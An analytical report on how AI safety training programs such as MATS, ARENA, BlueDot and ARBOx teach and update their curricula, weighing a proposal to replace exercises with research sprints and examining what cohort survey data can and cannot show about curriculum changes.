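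MATS held the discussions because its summer fellows had written good research plans but were much weaker at explaining how their research would make AI safer. However, the discussions took place during the research phase, when fellows were busiest. The median fellow attended four of the seven, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer. There is little sign that the discussions fixed the weakness. The average grade for research plans was 74 out of 100 in the summer, and the median in the winter was 76, which is too small a difference to show improvement. Fellows also reported less improvement in explaining the purpose of their work than in technical depth, breadth of knowledge or research taste (good judgment about what to investigate and how).

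For summer 2024, MATS cut the series to five weeks and picked a few core readings for each week, because many fellows hadn't had time for the full lists. MATS's *Summer 2026* mentions no common course or reading list. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end. What they read in between depends on the project.

MATS now tests applicants on some of what it might otherwise have to teach. In the application round that closed in September 2026, MATS gave people applying for empirical research one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. Only those who passed could apply to streams, which are groups of fellows working on one mentor's or team's agenda. A stream may add its own requirements. One on AI control asked for solid Python and preferred people who knew the control literature or tools such as Inspect. So MATS can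 do without a syllabus partly because BlueDot, ARENA and others maintain theirs, an arrangement that a program for beginners couldn't copy.

### How mentors and research managers pass on current methods

According to MATS, fellows use the early weeks to refine a project idea, learn how their mentor prefers to work and get a sense of what good progress looks like in open-ended research. The large stream that includes Anthropic's mentors starts with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some of the projects before stating their preferences. The pitches work like a syllabus that researchers rewrite for every cohort. Old topics drop out without anyone having to remove them, because researchers don't pitch topics they have lost interest in.

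MATS has added mentors faster than fellows. It had 15 mentors for 60 fellows in summer 2023 and 57 for 98 in summer 2025, and it planned on 100 for 120 in summer 2026. A single set of exercises could not keep up with that many people's research.

Some fellows get much more teaching from their mentors than others. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows estimated that the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each fellow, but the mean was three, so some people received far more than most. In 2026, MATS promised fellows only one hour a week, although two or three was not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley. Mentors also differ in what they are willing to teach. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch.

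The research manager role at MATS grew out of a trial with one mentor, Ethan Perez, in autumn 2023. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether they needed more computing power or had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a summary, which he said provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS had previously offered confidential coaching, but two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, so nobody was well placed to notice if both had the same problem. Research managers don't necessarily know the latest methods, but they free the mentor to spend meetings discussing experiments. Rocket and colleagues reported that research management gave the median fellow about ten more productive hours over the winter program.

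Workshops and seminars matter less. MATS held 23 seminars in summer 2023, found attendance was low, and cut the number to 12 that winter. The winter workshops covered practical subjects such as evaluating language models and turning a vague idea into a concrete question. The median fellow still considered workshops and seminars a small part of the program's value.

The 2023 program also lacked reliable technical help. Fellows got stuck on bugs or on learning TransformerLens. Some mentors helped, but technical support wasn't part of the coaches' job. MATS considered adding office hours. ARENA's teaching assistants deal with such problems all day, so a program that replaces exercises with projects shouldn't assume it can do without teaching assistants.

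### Nanda's advice for new interpretability researchers

Neel Nanda's stream is the exception to the decline in shared teaching, because it still has its own training phase. Thirty people took part online in late 2023. For three weeks, they watched Nanda do research, heard lectures, discussed four papers and programmed in pairs. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chose ten of them for the fellowship, mainly based on their sprints.

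According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mathematics mailing list, about 32 people would take a five-week version from February 2 to March 6, 2026. The preparation had become looser in the meantime. For the previous round, Nanda told applicants that their learning would be unstructured and self-driven, and that they would decide how to divide three part-time weeks between talks, papers and projects of a few days.

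Nanda also writes guides for people who study alone, and has revised his advice several times. An early guide, written with Jess Smith, started with mathematics, linear algebra first. It now directs readers to a later guide as a better starting point. That guide, his *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out steps with success criteria, so that readers could skip anything they could already do. Much of it was a commentary on McDougall's tutorials. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* shortened the advice for a weekend hackathon. Participants were to watch a video on transformers, skim a TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into Colab and pick an open problem.

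The most detailed version is Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), which puts a limit on how long to study:

1. Spend no more than a month on the basics. Build a small transformer, for which Nanda recommends ARENA's exercises, and learn to code a few core techniques.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Move on to sprints of one or two weeks. After each one, switch to something else unless the project looks really promising.

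A learner who used all the time allowed would start their first sprint after about two months. Nanda lists four techniques as essential: swapping internal values between runs, training linear probes, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model. Learners need to be able to write code that uses an SAE, but they don't have to train one.

One practice task falls between an exercise and a project. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model and subtracts the average internal values for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. They add the difference to the small model's internal values while it writes, and have another model rate how happy the text sounds. Learners know what result to expect, but they still have to choose a layer, decide how much to add and check that the text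 makes sense.

For the throwaway projects, Nanda says that anyone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and that after two or three dead ends they can choose another problem. Each project should end with at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently. An exercise with a published solution gives little practice in any of this, because the participant knows that the approach will work.

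The advice to start early isn't new, and the weekend guide urged starting even sooner. The bigger changes concern what to study. The 2025 guide warns newcomers about fads, meaning subjects that are very popular for a year or so, until researchers make some progress, find many limitations and move on. Nanda adds that reasoning models call for a major rethink of many interpretability methods. The guide also treats language models as a main tool for both learning and coding. Nanda dated the section on learning with them to early September 2025 and said he expected it to go out of date fast. The models he recommended there are now old. Curriculum maintainers could also date their sections so that readers know which advice to check first.

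The guide is about interpretability, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. Nanda calls interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, with plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and quick feedback. Reinforcement learning also has plenty of teaching material, but a training run may take hours to reveal a mistake, so a month of basics followed by projects might not work as well there.

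### The proposal to turn ARENA into research sprints

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Lovkush (TheManxLoiner on LessWrong) cited Nanda's advice in support of a bigger change. Lovkush suggested replacing ARENA's exercises with four one-week research sprints, after an optional preparatory week. Lovkush had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, and was a research manager at MATS but wrote in a personal capacity.

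| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0 | Research engineering, project management and working with others |
| 1 | Interpretability |
| 2 | Evaluations |
| 3 | Model organisms, using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| 4 | A subject of the participant's choice, or work on open-source software |

In the preparatory week, participants would learn to set up computing infrastructure, estimate how many GPUs an experiment needs and use coding agents safely. ARENA's notebooks would become an entry requirement, which applicants could meet by passing an automated quiz. MATS fellows could mentor the sprints and get a week's practice at supervising people.

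Lovkush argued that a lack of the skills ARENA teaches isn't what holds the field back. Its exercises are small and self-contained, and they have correct answers and tests, so participants know when they have finished. Participants can pass every test in a notebook without choosing an experiment, setting up the machines, deciding what would count as evidence or judging whether a disappointing result comes from a wrong idea or a bug in the code, all of which a researcher has to do.

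One former ARENA participant who had since completed MATS largely agreed. They thought most of the valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises hadn't made them a much better researcher. They most valued the confidence to pursue research, the relationships they formed and the validation of getting in. They also pointed out that coding agents can now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks.

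This criticism applies most to ARENA's older exercises. The proposal seems to predate the 2026 expansion, because it mentions control exercises as something ARENA might write. Some of the new sets require more judgment, such as the one where participants work out why an experiment on emergent misalignment failed. But even in those sets, somebody else has chosen the question and knows the answer. ARENA's final project week is the only part where participants have to find their own question, and the proposal would extend that to the whole course.

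Nanda's guide only partly supports Lovkush's proposal. Nanda recommends sprints of this length after a few weeks of much smaller projects, which the proposal leaves out. He also advises people to keep going when a sprint goes well, but under the proposal they would have to change subject every Monday.

### Replies from ARENA staff and others

The main objection was that few people would arrive prepared. One commenter calculated that someone who spent one day every two weeks on the notebooks would need most of a year to qualify. Lovkush replied that most of the value lies in a few of the notebooks and that people don't have to finish them. As a participant, Lovkush had worked through only two of the five or so large interpretability notebooks and was still able to help teach the interpretability week later. Preparation time depends on how much the quiz would cover. One of Lovkush's examples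 was a test on four notebooks, which would take about eight weeks to prepare for at the commenter's pace if each notebook took a day.

JamesH, a member of ARENA's staff, said that people generally struggle to work through the materials alone, so a program that required them might not get enough applicants. Another commenter worried about losing skilled programmers who had no time to prepare, and saw the sprints as a follow-up to ARENA.

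JamesH also thought that ARENA would add less as a research program than as a skills program. MATS and several other organizations already offer research projects, while relatively few teach people the skills to start one.

Several people doubted that sprints would need fewer teachers. JamesH expected sprints to need more, at least for people early in their careers. Another commenter predicted that participants would be rusty, lose hours to problems with tools, and go back to the ARENA notebooks together before they could start. This commenter suggested projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals and substantial preparation by the organizers. Lovkush first argued that sprints would be easier to scale because they wouldn't need teaching assistants, but later edited the post to say that this was no longer an important benefit.

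Part of the disagreement is about who comes to ARENA. Lovkush described participants as halfway to a research career and already able to do a solid sprint. That may be true of some, but only eight of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort had earlier experience in AI safety. The two sides hardly disagree about people who are further along. JamesH once advised that someone who can learn interpretability on their own would probably find better ways to improve at it than attending ARENA.

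Two comparisons would help settle the argument, but neither side has published results for them. The first would compare people who attend ARENA with similar people who don't get in. ARENA has looked at this privately, and JamesH said attendance seemed to help applicants near the cutoff, but that could be because other programs are impressed by ARENA's name. The second would compare four weeks of exercises with four weeks of sprints for the same kind of participant.

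JamesH guessed that they disagreed about both. Lovkush accepted that attending ARENA is better than not attending and said that only the second comparison mattered to the proposal. JamesH expected the sprints to work better for people who already knew the materials, so their views on that comparison are fairly close too. They mainly disagree about how many such people exist and whether another research program is the best use of ARENA's time.

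### What ARBOx shows

Lovkush's main evidence came from ARBOx, Oxford's two-week version of ARENA. At least four people who took it went on to competitive fellowships: one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs in London and one at MATS. Lovkush suspected they would have had a good chance without it. And if two weeks had made the difference, it wasn't clear what ARENA's other three weeks added.

JamesH drew the opposite conclusion, that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. Both conclusions fit the evidence, because the course selected people who were already strong. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) described the ideal applicant as someone with a fairly strong technical background but no experience of interpretability. Deciding between the two conclusions would require knowing what happened to similar people who didn't attend. If 40 people took ARBOx, for example, four fellowships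 would be a success rate of 10%. The course probably made no difference if 10% of similar people who didn't attend also won fellowships, but it probably helped a lot if only 2% did.

Lester, the president of OAISI, who had worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third rounds, had another explanation. He thought much of the benefit came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people may gain mostly in the first week or two. That would explain why a short course could do well without implying that the rest of ARENA is wasted. When surveyed, ARBOx participants rated their agreement that the course had developed their technical skills at 9.15 out of 10 on average. Of the 19 who answered in the second round, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted a longer course. Lester warned that answers given at the end of a course can mislead, and said OAISI was following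 up after six months.

The second ARBOx course also devoted a larger share of its time to projects than ARENA does. It had seven days of exercises and three days of projects (30% of the course), compared with one week in five for projects at ARENA. A supporter of sprints could therefore argue that project work contributed to ARBOx's record.

### BlueDot's course followed by a project

BlueDot offers the reading course and the project one after the other. Its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives participants 25 hours to extend a paper or improve research code. An expert leads a weekly one-hour check-in for a group of about eight. (BlueDot elsewhere gives the length as 30 hours, which may include the meetings.) The expert helps participants choose a manageable project and fix their approach, but doesn't teach them to code.

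This addresses some of the objections to Lovkush's plan. Most participants will have just taken the Technical AI Safety course, so they don't need a separate quiz, and the project is about the size the commenter recommended. It also lasts several weeks, so someone who runs into a broken library loses an evening instead of a fifth of their sprint.

Past participants have reproduced METR findings, repeated published evaluations using Inspect and fixed bugs in TransformerLens. The bug fixes are especially useful to other courses because the library has so few maintainers. Everyone also publishes a write-up, so the next program can judge them on more than a certificate. Lovkush wanted participants in the ARENA sprints to publish write-ups too.

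However, BlueDot's course consists mostly of reading, so someone can finish it without placing a hook or training a probe. Anyone who wants to do an interpretability project would have to learn that within the 25 hours or let a coding assistant do it. A few days of ARENA's exercises between the course and the project would help, and participants could choose the ones they need for their project.

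### What projects keep current, and what they miss

When fellows learn through research projects, some of what they learn stays current without a curriculum maintainer. They read recent papers because they have to know whether someone has already answered their question. If a library is broken, they find out on the first day and fix it or use something else. Mentors can also change the projects often, particularly since MATS (2026) moved to three fellowships a year.

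But somebody still has to choose the mentors, and that choice largely determines what fellows learn. In summer 2023, about a fifth of MATS projects involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, though the two categories may not match exactly. MATS thought interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce it. With about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it also worried that its choice of mentors could steer the whole field. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 were returning from the previous program, so an old agenda can stay for several cohorts if nobody reconsiders it. A program like this should review its list of mentors as carefully as BlueDot reviews its readings.

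Fellows also inherit their mentor's opinions. Nanda's 2023 training phase included lectures on SAEs and a discussion of *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper that used them. By September 2025, he was telling newcomers that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research, which included papers he had worked on. The 2023 teaching was as current as it could have been, since nobody knew yet how well SAEs would do. A reading course could have included a skeptic's view, but a fellow with one mentor may not hear that view unless the mentor brings it up. MATS could ask every fellow to discuss their research plan with a mentor from another stream, which would take an hour.

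Fellows may also miss foundations that their project doesn't require. Someone who spends 12 weeks on probes may never train a model with reinforcement learning, and may not realize that it matters for their next job. But fellows in the winter of 2023–24 reported more improvement in breadth of knowledge than in technical depth. They also had seminars and strategy discussions, and most worked alongside people from other streams, so the projects alone may not explain that result. A remote program with nothing but projects would probably produce narrower researchers.

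Projects also rarely produce material that the next beginner can work through. A paper reports what worked but usually omits the order in which someone should learn it. Someone still has to turn it into a lesson, and ARENA has done some of this work. Fellows in Nanda's summer 2025 stream worked on emergent misalignment and on interpreting reasoning models, and by February 2026 McDougall had written exercise sets on both.

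## Checking whether a revised curriculum teaches better

ARENA finished its big expansion between two cohorts that answered nearly the same survey, so their answers give a rough before-and-after comparison. The seventh cohort took the course in January 2026 with the old material, and the eighth took it in May and June with the new exercises. On average, the eighth cohort reported no more progress than the seventh and less enjoyment. However, the cohorts were small and differed in many other ways, so these results don't show whether the new exercises teach better or worse than the old material.

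### Ratings before and after the expansion

ARENA surveyed all 29 people in its seventh cohort and all 26 who finished its eighth. Participants rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the course and again on the last day.

| Average rating out of 10 | Seventh cohort | Gain | Eighth cohort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
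| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Enjoyment of the program | 9.7 | | 8.8 | |

ARENA reports the eighth cohort's final interpretability rating as 6.4 in its summary but 6.3 in its account of the interpretability week, so the gain may be 2.6 instead of 2.7.

Interpretability is the only one of the three subjects in which the gain shrank, by about 0.6 points. Whether this means anything depends on how much gains vary from person to person, which ARENA doesn't publish. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, which is only an assumption, the standard error of the difference between the cohorts is

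$$1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{29} + \frac{1}{26}} \approx 0.41$$

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 or even 0.7. The 0.6 gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 1.1. ARENA has the individual answers, so it could settle the question by publishing a standard deviation with each average.

The survey could still have missed a real effect of the new material. On the same assumption, a revision would have to change the average gain by about 1.1 points for ARENA to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a change of 0.6 points that reliably would take about 98 people before the revision and 98 after it, or nearly four cohorts each, and ARENA would probably revise the exercises again before it had surveyed that many.

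Older surveys show how much ratings move when the course hardly changes. ARENA described the structure of its sixth program as "essentially identical" to that of the fifth, and the seventh as essentially identical to the sixth. The two earlier rows in the table come from ARENA's reports on the fifth and sixth cohorts.

| Cohort | People | Interpretability gain | Reinforcement learning gain | Evaluations gain | Enjoyment |
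|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (April–May 2025) | 28 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| Sixth (September–October 2025) | 27 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| Seventh (January–February 2026) | 29 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Eighth (May–June 2026) | 26 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 8.8 |

The interpretability gain rose by 0.9 points between the sixth and seventh cohorts, although ARENA had barely changed the course. A fall of 0.6 after a major revision is therefore unremarkable, and it only returns the gain to its fifth-cohort level. The sixth cohort's figures are also a little uncertain, because ARENA gives its starting interpretability rating as 3.7 in one place and 3.4 in another. The fifth cohort started at 3.4, so the 3.4 may have been left over from the earlier report.

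Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall in enjoyment. In the seventh cohort, 21 of 29 people gave the program a perfect 10, compared with 10 of 26 in the eighth. If both cohorts had been equally likely to give a 10, a difference this large would appear only about 1.5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the seventh cohort's rating was the highest ARENA had recorded, so almost any cohort would look worse by comparison. Only 8 of 27 people in the sixth cohort gave a 10, so the seventh looks like the unusual one.

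### What else changed between the cohorts

The two groups had different backgrounds. Twelve people in the eighth cohort held or were pursuing doctorates, up from seven. The number with more than a year's experience as software engineers fell from seven to four. Eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, up from three. ARENA thinks the eighth cohort's lower starting ratings reflect its many doctoral researchers from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know.

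Gains are hard to compare when cohorts start at different levels. The seventh cohort's confidence in building a deep Q-learning agent rose from 6.1 to 9.3, while the eighth's rose from 3.3 to 7.9. The eighth gained more points, 4.6 against 3.2, but the seventh could have gained at most 3.9 before reaching the maximum of 10. The seventh therefore made 82% of its possible improvement, compared with 69% for the eighth. Because the two measures rank the cohorts differently, a maintainer who chooses between them after seeing the results can reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

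Living conditions differed too. The seventh cohort stayed in good accommodation near the office. The eighth had a 40-minute commute and slept in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves. Four people also said the office was crowded enough to affect their concentration. Any of this could lower enjoyment, and tired people may also learn less.

The core staff stayed the same, but five teaching assistants rotated through the seventh program and three through the eighth. Neel Nanda spoke to the seventh cohort during its interpretability week but not to the eighth. The seventh cohort rated the teaching 8.9 and the eighth rated it 8.7, so the staffing changes probably didn't matter much.

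Pacing is the only difference that the expansion may have caused. ARENA listed nine topics for interpretability week in January and eleven in June, with five days to cover them both times. If the smaller gain is real, trying to cover too many topics in the week is a plausible reason.

Experience at MATS suggests that correcting statistically for participants' backgrounds would be hard. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes an attempt to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from the fellows' education, coding test scores and other application data. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, so most of what made one fellow do better than another was missing from the application. ARENA's cohorts are less than half that size, which would make the correction harder still.

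### What self-ratings leave out

Even if self-ratings were perfectly comparable, they would be a poor measure of whether a course is current. Participants can judge whether they understood a lesson, but beginners can't mark a course down for omitting a method they've never heard of. If ARENA had left out AI control, its eighth cohort could have ended the evaluation week just as confident. BlueDot's reading ratings have the same weakness.

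The questions also go out of date. ARENA's published before-and-after questions cover skills such as finding circuits, building deep Q-learning and PPO agents, and designing evaluations. None is specifically about RLVR, attribution graphs or AI control. The survey therefore mostly measured how well the eighth cohort learned the older part of the course, which had lost some of its time to newer subjects. Even if the revision taught the new methods well, these scores could have stayed the same or fallen.

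Replacing the questions would make it hard to compare cohorts. ARENA asked its fourth cohort, in 2024, to rate their skills out of 7, and only at the end of the course, so nobody can compare those answers with later ones. It would be better to keep a few questions permanently and add new ones one cohort before the material they cover. For example, ARENA has no exercises yet on training model organisms, but it could start asking participants now how well they could train one. By the time it added the exercises, it would know how people answer without them.

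Participants' confidence can also exceed their skill. The eighth cohort finished more confident about evaluations than about the other two subjects, and rated its ability to design an evaluation at 8.1, but some of its members asked ARENA to explain what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one.

ARENA has tried to address a related problem, which is that people may misjudge their own level at the start. Some participants in the sixth cohort said their ratings understated their progress because they had only discovered during the course how much they didn't know. Suppose someone rates their skill at 5 on the first day and 6 on the last, but by then thinks the first rating should have been 2. The survey records a gain of 1, although the person believes they gained 4.

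From the seventh cohort on, ARENA therefore asked participants at the end how accurate their first answers had been. In the seventh cohort, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or been about right. In the eighth, most said they had been about right, two said they had overestimated themselves, and a "significant minority" said they had underestimated themselves.

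This was worth asking, but ARENA can't use the answers to correct the ratings because it doesn't report by how much people were wrong. The corrections could be large. If eight people in the eighth cohort had rated themselves two points too low and two people had rated themselves two points too high, the average starting rating would be too low by

$$\frac{8 \times 2 - 2 \times 2}{26} \approx 0.46$$

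The true gain would then be smaller than the reported one by the same amount, which is most of the gap between the cohorts in interpretability. On the last day, ARENA could ask people to rate again how good they were at each skill on the first day. Their memories will be imperfect, and some will want to see progress, but they would give both ratings knowing what the subject involves.

### BlueDot's project results in 2024

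BlueDot Impact's 2024 alignment course has ended, but it provides a more objective measure because participants had to produce a project, which judges scored. BlueDot reported that 50% of participants in the June 2024 round submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. Judges rated 56% of the June submissions high-quality, compared with 42% in March. The share of all participants who produced a high-quality project therefore rose from 15% in March to 28% in June.

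The rise in submissions is probably real. If each round had 200 participants, as in the attendance example, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, and the rise was 14. Jones expected late submissions to add one to three points to the March figure, which would narrow the gap only slightly. The rise in quality is less certain because it was measured only among people who submitted something. With 72 projects in March and 100 in June, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, so chance could account for a 14-point rise.

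Neither result shows that the new readings taught people more, because BlueDot also made many changes to the projects. It kept participants in the same groups when the project phase began, after people in March had complained about being moved. It also gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, examples of good projects, weekly goals and clearer instructions for commenting on one another's work. BlueDot thought these changes might explain the better attendance in the project phase, and they are the obvious explanation for the extra submissions too. The templates could easily help someone finish a project without teaching them more about alignment.

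The judges also changed. BlueDot had previously used its own staff, its contacts and some discussion leaders. In June it formally recruited judges for the first time and tested applicants by having them score a project. The new judges may have been more generous. BlueDot could have checked by mixing 20 of the March projects in with the June ones, without telling the judges which were which. Higher scores for the March projects the second time would have shown that the standard had changed.

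BlueDot acknowledged that it used substitute measures for its main interest, whether graduates went on to do useful work. Such work can take years to appear, and it is hard to tell how much a course contributed to it. A maintainer deciding what to teach the next cohort needs a faster measure.

### Four checks and who does them

No single test covers broken code, weak teaching and outdated subjects, but a small program could afford four checks that together come close.

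| Check | What it tests | Closest thing a program reports |
|---|---|---|
| The same task for every cohort | Skills the course always teaches | MATS scores applicants on a standard test, but doesn't report repeating it at the end |
| Replicating a recent paper that the course hasn't covered | Whether participants can cope with new research | ARENA has a project week, but participants choose the subject |
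| Automated runs of every notebook | Whether the code works and gives the expected results | ARENA promises tested notebooks, but doesn't describe automated runs |
| A survey six months later | What participants used and what they lacked | MATS has surveyed alumni after about five months |

For the repeated task, a course could give participants two hours to judge whether a claim in a notebook about a small model is right. The notebook might contain a planted mistake, such as contributions that don't add up to the model's score. The task would need two versions of similar difficulty. Half the cohort would take version A on the first day and version B on the last, and the other half would do the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty cancels out. Graders shouldn't know which day an answer comes from, and each time they should regrade a few old answers to check that they haven't become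 stricter or more lenient. Participants should work without coding assistants, because otherwise scores will rise whenever the assistants improve.

According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a standard two-part test of research taste. They received a score and one of four grades, or the label "Cheated" if they had misused AI tools. In a later analysis, MATS (2026) recommended cutting the test to one part because the two overlapped. MATS could give a version of the test to fellows in their last week to see whether they had improved.

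The same analysis shows that a test can be easy to score and still measure the wrong thing. In three cohorts, a commercial coding test predicted who got into MATS, with a randomly chosen successful applicant outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings of their work. That may be partly because most people with low scores weren't admitted. The result is still a good reason to try a task on a few working researchers before relying on it. If they do no better than beginners, the task isn't measuring research skill.

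Mentors' ratings can't replace a test like this. Their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four consecutive MATS cohorts. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. Fellows a mentor liked tended to score well on everything, so a change in what fellows learned about one subject would hardly affect their ratings.

A task repeated across cohorts can test only what stays in the course. A cohort that spends two days on new methods may do slightly worse on it, even if the new methods were worth teaching, so the maintainer also needs to test how participants handle something new. In the final week, a course could give participants one day to reproduce a small result from a paper published after the exercises were finished. Coding assistants would be allowed here because researchers use them. Graders would check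 whether each participant chose a sensible baseline and checked the code, then ask for a ten-minute explanation of the result. Papers differ in difficulty, so two or three alumni should attempt the same one for comparison.

None of the three programs reports checking whether its revised curriculum teaches better. ARENA's final projects and the hackathon it added for the eighth cohort come closest, but it doesn't publish scores for either. Scores would be hard to compare anyway when participants pick subjects of different difficulty.

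Automated runs take the least work of the four checks. When ARENA first taught its evaluation week, in 2024, bugs in the code were the most common complaint in the enjoyment ratings, and a run on a fresh machine would probably have caught many of them. The run should also compare the main results with saved values, but it can't measure whether anybody learns from the notebook.

### Comparing two groups in the same cohort

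ARENA could avoid most of the problems with comparing its January and June cohorts by running an experiment within a single cohort. Because its newer exercise sets are largely independent, it could randomly assign half of the pairs to study probes one day while the other half study investigator agents. The next morning, everyone would take a short test on both subjects, and then the halves would swap. Each half would serve as the comparison for the other, with the same teachers and office.

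With 13 people in each half and the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin would be about 1.2 points. The true margin would be somewhat larger because people who work in pairs tend to get similar results. That is too imprecise to compare two versions of the same set unless one is much better. But people who have spent a day on probes should score much higher than people who haven't, and if they don't, the set needs work.

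ARENA participants also spend about two minutes a day filling in a form, which ARENA uses mainly to decide who should work together and to respond to requests. If ARENA added questions on how far people got and whether they could now do the central exercise without looking at the solution, it could compare the same exercise set across cohorts. It could then see which sets caused the trouble in interpretability week, instead of relying on one average for all eleven topics.

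### What is known about alumni

ARENA publishes participants' career status as of the last day of the course but doesn't appear to have published a later follow-up. Six people in the eighth cohort had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all of them had their offers before ARENA began. Two more were in hiring processes that started because they were at ARENA, compared with one in the seventh cohort. These numbers are far too small to judge a revision by.

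MATS has published much more. In notices for its summer 2026 program, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and MATS specifies that this applies to people who finished before 2025. In an earlier survey, MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of them were working on alignment. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing so, the true figure would be

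$$0.46 \times 0.78 \approx 36\%$$

and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The real number is probably towards the upper end, but people with good news may have been more likely to answer.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni of many cohorts what they had published. In the two most recent cohorts, 40% and 33% had published something since the program, compared with at least 64% in every earlier cohort. The recent fellows had had much less time to publish, so it would be premature to conclude that quality had declined. Surveying every cohort six months after it finishes would give each the same amount of time.

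BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. To judge a revised curriculum by this figure, an outsider would need to know what counts as impactful, how many graduates replied, and the results for each version of the course.

As with ARBOx's record, all of these figures mix the effect of teaching with the effect of selecting able people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes an audit of 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, who concluded that nobody had done the study needed to answer that question. The figures also reflect a program's reputation. When alumni in the 2025 survey explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections, and a syllabus can directly improve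 only the first of these.

Alumni surveys are more useful to a curriculum maintainer when they ask what people were missing. In late 2024, about five months after a four-month extension of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS contacted 36 people and 18 replied. Of those, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Few had struggled with basic programming, but they wanted more help with storing experimental results, managing software environments in a team, and using reinforcement learning to train language models. ARENA added its exercises on RLVR more than a year after this survey.
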